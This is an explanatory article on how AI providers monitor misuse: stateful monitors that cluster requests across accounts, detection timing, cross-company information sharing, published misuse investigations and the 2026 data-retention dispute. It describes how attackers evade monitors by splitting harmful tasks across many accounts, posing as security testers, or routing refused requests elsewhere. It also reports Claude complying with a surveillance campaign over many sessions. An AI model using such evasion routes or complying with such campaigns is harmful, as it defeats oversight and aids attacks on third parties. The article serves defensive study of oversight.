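A real-time monitor can withhold an answer, but it has only moments to act and can use only what has happened so far. A later review can cover the whole history, including what the user did next, and leaves time for human judgement, but it cannot take back an answer. Companies use both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that look for particular kinds of harm during a conversation, alongside human review. An Anthropic risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate safeguards.

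Microsoft describes a slower process for its Azure OpenAI Service. Software scores a customer's pattern of use by how often classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI model usually checks the flagged material, and authorised employees may examine unclear cases. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unlike an automatic block, this normally gives the customer, who may be an honest toxicologist, a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

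Pramod and colleagues created versions of their harmful conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. These flags are false alarms for a system meant to stop harmful actions, but the refused requests may still help a reviewer who wants to know what the user is trying to do.

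Brown and colleagues (2026), who study attacks spread over many accounts, measure detection delay by counting the attacker's turns before the monitor flags a harmful one. They stress that an attack succeeds if detection comes too late. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay by how much of a conversation or answer has passed before a correct alarm. They compared a simple monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as one safety score crosses a threshold, with tests that add up evidence over time. The simple monitor was faster on all their datasets, which covered mathematical errors, harmful answers and conversations with people who tried to provoke harmful replies. But one of the other tests caught more cases in the conversations, so waiting for more evidence had some benefit.

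In the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, most badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that did no harm themselves. This is partly because an AI agent needs time to act. The harm window for split tasks had a median length of ten messages, so a monitor had several chances to intervene. But when a person needs only one value, the window closes as soon as the answer appears.

The odds calculation shows how slow the accumulation of weak signs can be. In the example where a sign appears in 30% of a harmful user's requests and 10% of a harmless user's, a harmful user's requests provide an average of

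0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.1) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.22 bits

each. Reaching the 16.6 bits needed for even odds would take about 75 requests, but the split tasks in the benchmark had a median of seven. To reach even odds after seven requests, each would have to be about five times as likely from a harmful user as from a harmless one, even after allowing for the requests before it.

A company may still withhold one answer on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account. This works best when the crucial request comes last, because the monitor can then evaluate it in light of everything before it. If it comes first, only a check on that single exchange could stop the answer.

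## What if the requests are spread over many accounts?

Adding up evidence over an account works only if the account corresponds to one actor, meaning a person or group with a common aim. The provider knows which requests came from the same account, but not who ends up with the answers. Sun and colleagues, who study split tasks sent under unlinkable identities, distinguish grouping requests by account from grouping them by actor. An actor may use several accounts or share one with other actors.

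When one actor uses several accounts, each account holds only part of the evidence. In the earlier example, 11 signs in one account were enough to make harm more likely than not. If 11 accounts show one sign each, the chance of harm for each account is only about 0.003%, which is too low to justify acting on any of them.

Shared accounts cause the opposite problem, because a monitor may link unrelated requests from different people. Suppose three members of a family that shares a chatbot account happen to ask the questions about a bakery, a train and a back room. A monitor might infer that someone is planning a surprise party, although nobody is. An account used by thousands of employees would produce many such patterns by chance.

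### What remains visible

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case in which the company could learn little from the accounts about who was using them. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic restricts who may use Claude for it. According to Anthropic, the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax broke its rules by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

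A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned answers, which is an ordinary request. The campaigns stood out because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Network addresses and other technical data about the requests helped Anthropic identify the companies. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so one actor could be using many accounts, and requests from several actors could come through the same account.

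Two kinds of evidence can therefore remain when accounts are no longer informative: the content of the requests and how they arrive, including their timing and the payments behind them. Both were plentiful in this case because training a model takes a huge number of answers. Someone who needs one missing value may send only a few requests, which leaves very little of either kind of evidence.

### How the online stateful monitor works

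The online stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 groups requests by content, whichever account they come from. It processes each request as follows:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads the request and the conversation so far, gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, as in Anthropic's Clio.
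3. The software compares this list with the average list, or centroid, of each existing cluster of requests from all users. The request joins the closest cluster if the match is good enough and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations on file, without duplicates.
5. If enough suspicion has built up, a second language model reads the request alongside related conversations from the file and decides whether to allow or refuse it. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

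The comparison in the third step is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

similarity = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + … + e_d c_d

Here e is the request's list, c is the centroid and d is the number of entries in each. Suppose the lists have only two entries, the request is (0.6, 0.8), and two clusters have centroids at (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the request joins the first cluster. If both similarities had been below 0.9, it would have started a third cluster.

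Using centroids makes the method fast enough for live traffic. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 1,000 clusters, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons, one per centroid, instead of 100,000. If the method regrouped all conversations from scratch, as Clio does, the computation would grow with the square of the number of conversations.

The second language model is much slower than a dot product, so the monitor uses it rarely. The monitor sends it a request if the request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the cluster meets two conditions. At least k stored conversations must exceed a minimum score, and the k highest scores must add up to more than a threshold. Suppose k is 5, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold is 2.5. Five conversations with scores of 0.6 add up to 3 and trigger a review, though none is very suspicious alone. One conversation at 0.95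 and four at 0.1 do not, because a single alarming conversation doesn't indicate a pattern.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated cyberattack tasks, each spread over separate accounts. They mixed the harmful conversations at random with harmless ones from public records of coding and web agents, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. The standard monitor used the same language model but judged each conversation alone. A task counted as caught if a monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and any refusal in a harmless conversation made that conversation a false positive.

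| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Online stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false positive rate of 1.47%, grouping conversations across accounts caught about 11 more campaigns per hundred. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations (last two rows). This is good evidence that a monitor misses information when it reads related conversations separately.

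The stateful monitor also tended to intervene sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Some of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns, since the measure counts a missed campaign as running to its end. But 25 steps is a long delay if the harm lies in one answer. Only about 1% of requests went to the second language model, so the extra waiting time was negligible for the other 99%.

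Recall can also overstate the protection a monitor provides. A campaign counts as caught even if the monitor refuses only its last harmful request, when the attacker may already have most of the answers.

### From simulation to real traffic

A false positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 wrongly refused conversations for every million harmless ones. Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal in its trial, or 500 in a million. The units differ, since a conversation can contain many exchanges, but the gap is still large. A company could send the flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of refusing them. At five minutes each, 14,700 reviews would take 1,225 hours.

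Harmful conversations are also far rarer in real traffic than the one in a hundred used in the test. At the test's ratio, up to about 40% of refusals could be correct. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, fewer than one refusal in 1,400 would be correct, even if the monitor refused every harmful conversation. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. However, harmful conversations were still about a thousand times more common in their larger test than in this example.

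The choice of harmless traffic may also make the result look better than it is. Records of agents fixing software or filling in web forms are realistic, but they probably include little honest work that resembles an attack. Brown and colleagues also chose a deliberately strict policy that forbade security competition exercises. They did this to have realistic tasks to test on, and don't argue that a company should refuse such exercises. Under that policy, students and professionals who practise on them would probably have far more than 1.47% of their conversations interrupted.

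A later test on ordinary chat produced more false positives. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the monitor and ran it on real prompts from public chat collections. It blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, while a classifier that judged each prompt alone blocked 0.35%. They also found that the monitor stopped most attackers who did not adapt to it, but few who did.

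Their version is less selective than the original. Its second language model reviews every cluster that reaches five members, even if the cluster doesn't look suspicious. If the model judges a cluster harmful, the system blocks every later prompt that joins it. This design may explain part of the tenfold increase, and Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the reviewing model could make the increase smaller.

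The blocked clusters point to a problem that any such system has to manage. An account monitor uses only each person's own history, but when a monitor groups requests across accounts, someone with a clean history may have an answer blocked because strangers asked suspicious questions on the same subject. An honest user can't easily avoid or explain this, since the evidence comes from conversations they have never read.

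### Do short, ordinary requests still form groups?

The simulated campaigns suited clustering fairly well. An agent's conversation contains a lot of text about its task, and Brown and colleagues argue that the parts of a divided task share subtle features because they have a common aim. They acknowledge that the method needs repeated, related evidence. A one-line question gives an embedding model much less to work with.

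Clustering requests across accounts can fail in two ways. It can separate requests that belong together. The surprise-party planner's questions about a bakery, a train and a back room have different subjects, so they are likely to land in three clusters, each full of other people's questions on the same subject. Clustering can also group requests from unrelated people. Thousands of requests for the boiling point of water will form one tight cluster, but this only shows that many people want to know it.

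In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a different system to address the first problem. They describe the parts of a split task as sharing "negligible embedding similarity", so an ordinary embedding model won't group them. They collected about 8,700 harmful aims and 250,000 harmless ones, had language models divide each into separate requests, and trained an encoder to place the parts of a harmful aim close together even when their subjects differ. When a new request lands near earlier ones, the system can apply its verdict on them to the new request. A second encoder without this training makes the system less likely to flag people merely because their requests share a topic.

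When tested on aims absent from its training data, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate below 0.2%, without using any information about accounts. This suggests a model can learn which ordinary-looking questions tend to belong to the same harmful plan. However, language models wrote the split requests in both the training and test data, and real people may divide their questions differently. When Sun and colleagues later ran the public version of TwinGate on other traffic, some settings blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary, unrelated requests.

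Knowing that certain questions fit together also doesn't show that the same person asked them. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a day, and 1% of them ask each of the three party questions, independently of one another. If everyone has one account, we would expect only about one person to ask all three by chance, so an account that contains all three stands out. If accounts don't reliably identify people, the company has 10,000 questions of each kind and 10¹² ways to choose one of each. The planner's three questions are one of those combinations, and if their wording is ordinary, the company can't use it to tell which one.

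The company may receive exactly the same requests at the same times whether three strangers ask the party questions or one planner asks them under three names. A monitor with no other information must respond to both cases in the same way, just as a classifier must give identical exchanges the same score. A better language model might detect sooner that the questions could be used to plan a party, but it still could not determine whether anyone was going to combine the answers.

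In August 2026, Sun and colleagues found that stateful defences become much weaker when a service cannot link the identities behind related requests. They conclude that a monitor needs evidence or limits from outside the conversation, such as reliable links between accounts, a user's reputation, payment records or a real cost for opening new accounts. Identity checks can supply some of this, but every such requirement makes access harder for some honest people, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

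The content of requests is still useful despite these limits. A rare question can stand out even when it comes from a new account, and a company can refuse to answer a dangerous question without knowing who asked it. Clustering helps most when the requests are distinctive or numerous, as they were in the distillation campaigns and the simulated attacks, and least when they are a few short questions that thousands of other people also ask.

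### What providers tell one another

An actor can also use several companies' services, so that no single company holds all the requests. The main public arrangement for sharing information is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

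The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models and their safeguards, including known ways of getting past them.
- **Threats:** possible threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators that can help identify them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.

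Companies may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving systems that detect misuse. The Forum kept the scope narrow because it expects companies to take part for longer if they receive mostly information they can act on.

By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information of all three kinds. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts about cybersecurity and biology, and planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. In May it reported that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither publication gives the number of actors or accounts the companies identified this way, so outsiders cannot judge how well the sharing works.

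In the distillation case, for example, Anthropic used observations from industry partners to help confirm who was behind some of the campaigns, and then shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation through the Forum. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers a wider range of misuse. In it, Anthropic says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and that it hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

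A shared indicator can be much stronger evidence than an ordinary-looking request. Suppose a payment detail reported by one company matches half of the harmful accounts at another, but only one in 10,000 harmless ones. A match then multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 5,000. That is about 12 bits of evidence, or nearly as much as eight signs that each triple the odds. If one account in 100,000 is harmful, a matching account has about a 5% chance of being harmful, which justifies a closer look but not a ban.

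Sharing can also spread mistakes. If the second company passes on its own warning about the matching account, a third company may receive both warnings and count the same evidence twice. An innocent person could then lose access to several services because of one error. Companies can reduce this risk by recording where each warning came from and checking it against their own evidence before they act.

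The law may discourage some sharing between competitors, although people disagree about how much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. Its executive director asked a US House subcommittee in June for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed US bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

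There is a similar disagreement about institutions. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and government agencies can share information about threats. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on established trust is faster than starting again. Either approach could help companies recognise a known group or a repeated method.

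It is much less clear that either would help with short, ordinary questions. The Forum's agreement covers threats and flaws, and nothing in its categories suggests that companies pool their users' everyday requests. A company that has answered one routine question has no threat actor or technical indicator to report, even if the same user has asked three of its competitors the remaining questions.

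## What have companies found by reviewing accounts?

Most evidence for monitoring accounts has so far come from simulations. Evidence from real misuse comes mainly from AI companies, which publish reports on users they have investigated and banned. The reports describe what investigators found in the accounts and sometimes what first drew their attention.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

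The operation was a large split task. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents, and each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Their software kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions, so someone who read all the sessions together could understand the plan far better than one who read a single job.

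It is less clear whether Anthropic found the campaign by joining sessions. The company says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It doesn't explain which system detected the attack or how long the group had been active by then. The volume of traffic may have been enough to trigger detection, because at its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second.

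After the alarm, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began developing new ways to investigate large distributed attacks. Account review helped establish the extent of the campaign, regardless of what first revealed it.

### What started the investigations of 2026

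Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. The biology chapter describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

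One of these investigations began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the application mentioned a military research institute.

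The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its developer had built a system that sent another company's model the requests Claude would refuse. The classifier had stopped Claude from helping with one application, but only the wider investigation revealed that the service was designed to get around such refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the network that carried the traffic, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks.

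In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic discovered this in May 2026 but does not say how. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers therefore limited the harm during the weeks before anyone reviewed the account.

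A third researcher needed much less time, using the more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The request came through a reseller's account, which passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Even a same-day review could have come too late to keep the researcher from getting this help.

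The remaining biology cases concerned toxins that could also lead to new medicines. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. In one case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of certain proteins vague in progress reports. This could be a warning sign, though a scientist might also want to protect unpublished work. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not need to prove that either researcher had a harmful purpose.

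Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so companies also need evidence about accounts and institutions. It also cites the cases to argue for keeping some user data. But institutional evidence has limits too. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

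### When the account belongs to someone else

A cyber case in the same report shows how an attacker can hide among honest customers. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners, so any one account's history would have shown two people's activity.

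The activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic investigated and disrupted the campaign but does not say how it was discovered. The case would be evidence for monitoring what users ask only if the content of the requests exposed the activist, rather than, for example, a customer noticing an unexpected bill.

A long record of innocent use can also be misleading. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was developing software for armed drones. The team used eight of them only for ordinary work. It had created its accounts by early 2026 but did not start the drone project until mid-May.

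Some of Anthropic's investigations started with outside tips. A tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and one from OpenAI led it to an account producing political posts about Kenya in batches of 50. Others had already noticed suspicious activity in both cases, so neither is evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring would have found it.

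### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how people usually misuse a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped find them. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques attackers use.

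They recorded 13,873 uses of these techniques, and the median account used 16 different ones. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in, but these accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues argue that it stood out because its software linked the steps into an attack that Claude could carry out with little human help. This supports looking at how requests fit together. However, Anthropic designed the risk score, which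 includes what investigators know about the actor, so it is not an independent test of that idea.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have started using AI for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is a good source on extended cyber misuse, but it probably includes few brief exchanges. The company describes the 832 accounts it studied as "just a subset" of those it banned, chosen because it had enough detail to assess their techniques thoroughly. Someone who asked one question and left would rarely provide that much detail. In addition, 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which people often use for long programming tasks.

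### OpenAI's search for patterns

OpenAI gives a similar reason for looking beyond single answers. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. The company says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" to avoid disrupting ordinary users. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when its public reporting began, and October 2025.

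OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking user with several accounts who asked ChatGPT for pieces of code that could become part of malware. The model refused openly malicious requests but supplied other code that OpenAI describes as not inherently malicious. The user kept revising the same code in different conversations, which suggested ongoing development rather than occasional experimentation. OpenAI also knew that the people behind the accounts had posted about their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. The pattern in the conversations might have been much less convincing without those posts.

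Account histories can also show what happened after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports that suggested the operation had gone ahead without its help. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would have concluded that the safeguards had worked.

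Sometimes an unrelated question is revealing. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The tax question was harmless, but the stated occupation was unusually helpful to investigators. More careful criminals will not volunteer such information, so cases like this may make account review look easier than it is.

### Caught cases and missed cases

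The companies chose these cases from the misuse they had caught. Anthropic says its September report presents the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. Neither company estimates how many similar operations it missed, so nobody can calculate the recall of account review, which is the share of all such operations that it catches.

Long campaigns are also easier to find than short exchanges, because they give investigators more chances to notice something. Suppose 100 people run long campaigns, while 1,000 others each get harmful help from one short answer. If investigators find 90% of the campaigns and 1% of the short exchanges, they will report 90 campaigns and 10 short exchanges. Readers might conclude that long campaigns are nine times as common as short exchanges, when they are a tenth as common.

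The published cases are a tiny part of all enforcement. Anthropic reports on its transparency site that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The cyber study covered 832 accounts over a different but overlapping period, or fewer than one for every 10,000 of those bans. Most bans may be unrelated to the kinds of misuse in the case studies, since Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions.

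Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because some innocent people may never appeal, the company may wrongly reject some appeals, and the bans came from many kinds of checks. Still, 42,000 reversals show that wrongful bans are not rare in absolute terms.

Companies also have their own reasons to publish misuse reports, which can reassure customers and governments that a company is vigilant and strengthen the case for policies it already favours. The radio station WDBO carried a story noting that Anthropic's September report appeared while the company was planning to sell shares to the public.

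These interests are a reason for caution, but they don't make the cases false. Some have outside support. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own findings on methods used in one of the espionage operations. Anthropic also describes its own failures, which a company wouldn't do merely to advertise its safeguards. In one surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened.

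### Did any case turn on a short answer?

None of these cases depended on a short, predictable answer. In the closest ones, individual messages or requests looked ordinary, but investigators had much more material to examine.

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, about 4,700 artificial personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", because the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. Many of the messages may have been brief, but a flirtatious reply can be worded in many ways. Claude also handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, so the studio needed far more from it than a single missing answer.

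In a case closer to the problem of short harmful answers, an Iranian user divided malware projects into harmless-looking web development requests, using free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work among smaller sessions. Investigators also found a one-line command for wiping a drive, which is the closest example in Anthropic's report to a dangerous one-line answer. Anthropic mentions the command only as one item in a large collection of tools, and does not say that it led to the investigation or that anyone could have recognised the user's aim from that line alone.

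A Russian procurement manager made even more ordinary requests, about price quotes, tender documents and suppliers. Anthropic acknowledges that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But the manager also had Claude write longer briefings, which gave context for the small requests by explicitly describing the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

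Someone who needs only one missing value has no reason to ask for such a briefing. If that person gets the value by asking one ordinary question and never returns, a review of the account will find only that question. The lack of published cases is therefore poor evidence that this kind of misuse is rare, because the reports would look much the same if it were common but unrecognised.

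## Can accounts be monitored without keeping people's conversations?

Anyone who reviews an account's history needs the conversations or some record of them, but many businesses buy access to AI models on condition that the provider keeps no such record. Under this arrangement, called zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. A law firm can then use a model on a client's case without leaving a copy of the file with the provider. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether they could safely offer zero data retention with their strongest models. By the end of the year, both were testing ways to monitor conversations without their own staff being able to read them.

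### How much a monitor has to remember

With zero data retention, a provider's classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but they cannot compare it with earlier requests if no record of those requests remains.

The provider can keep a smaller record instead of the full text. Under its zero-data-retention agreements, Anthropic stores conversations only where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. These results take up little space. The running total of suspicion in change-point detection, for example, is only one number per account.

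A score leaves out what the conversation was about, though. Suppose a classifier gives a risk of 0.01 to each of the surprise-party planner's questions about a bakery, a train and a back room. The record then holds three low scores, as it would after three questions about the weather, and nobody can tell from it that the party questions fit together. A checklist of what each user has obtained, like the one in Magnet, would preserve the connection, but it would be a sensitive record.

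Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia thinks the two companies disagreed about how much original text a provider needs in addition to such signals.

### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all prompts and answers for 30 days if they used Claude Fable 5 or other models of similar ability. The rule mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention. Nothing changed for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

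Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by the need to analyse requests together. Some people probe a model's safeguards with hundreds of slightly different prompts, and espionage or extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. Under the rule, no employee could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open anything an automated system flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

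Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers in regulated industries generally understood the security argument for the rule but still found it hard to accept, for two practical reasons. First, a bank that lets another company store sensitive data has to tell its own clients, change contracts and arrange for audits. Second, rules restrict who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. The customers had their own trained and cleared staff for this work, which would not have included Anthropic's reviewers.

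In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said could find such patterns without giving its staff access to the conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking exchanges one by one was no longer enough, but disagreed that the provider had to hold readable copies. OpenAI had not yet published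 the technical details, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. The system entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

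In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention for almost three months, without the safeguard it had called essential in August. Anthropic may have considered large, well-known companies unlikely attackers, but the exception suggests it could tolerate the risk from selected customers for a while.

The compromise also changed the meaning of zero data retention. Under the older arrangement, nobody had to keep a copy of conversations for safety purposes. Anthropic retains nothing under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but The Stack pointed out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

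### Comparing the two designs

Both systems add a second layer to the classifiers that check each exchange. The software saves the conversation in storage the customer controls, and an automated monitor reads related conversations together and triggers an alert if it finds a worrying pattern. The table combines the companies' descriptions with those in Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

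| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage as an alternative | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the monitor reads | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers |
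| What the provider's staff receive | The alert's category and severity | No conversation content |
| Who investigates | The customer, who may share evidence with OpenAI | The customer's security team |
| Who can act | The customer and OpenAI | The customer |

The keys protect the stored copies from thieves and curious employees, but the monitor still has to read the text to judge it. If a customer withdrew the monitor's access, the monitoring would stop, so the provider has to limit its strongest models to customers whose text the monitor can read.

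The designs differ mainly in their alerts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a narrow signal that identifies the type of activity the monitor has found, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act. If there were eight categories of activity and four levels of severity, an alert would have 32 possible values and carry at most 5 bits. That is far too little information to reveal a confidential contract, but it is also too little for anyone at OpenAI to check whether the monitor was right.

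Anthropic's announcement describes alerts that go directly to the customer and mentions no similar alert to Anthropic. A customer can collect a Safety Case from its storage or feed it into its security team's existing software. The team then looks up the conversations in the customer's own records. Anthropic can still block individual exchanges in real time, and if it keeps classifier results, as it does under its older agreements, it will also have some evidence of repeated violations.

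When businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. According to Pogorelec, employees of the cloud provider cannot read the conversations either. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business has to choose each one it needs.

### When OpenAI can still keep or read content

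A promise of zero retention can have many exceptions, as OpenAI's current documentation shows. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' use of its models for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect people from harm. The logs may include prompts and answers. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have that content left out, and they then become responsible for making sure their users follow the rules.

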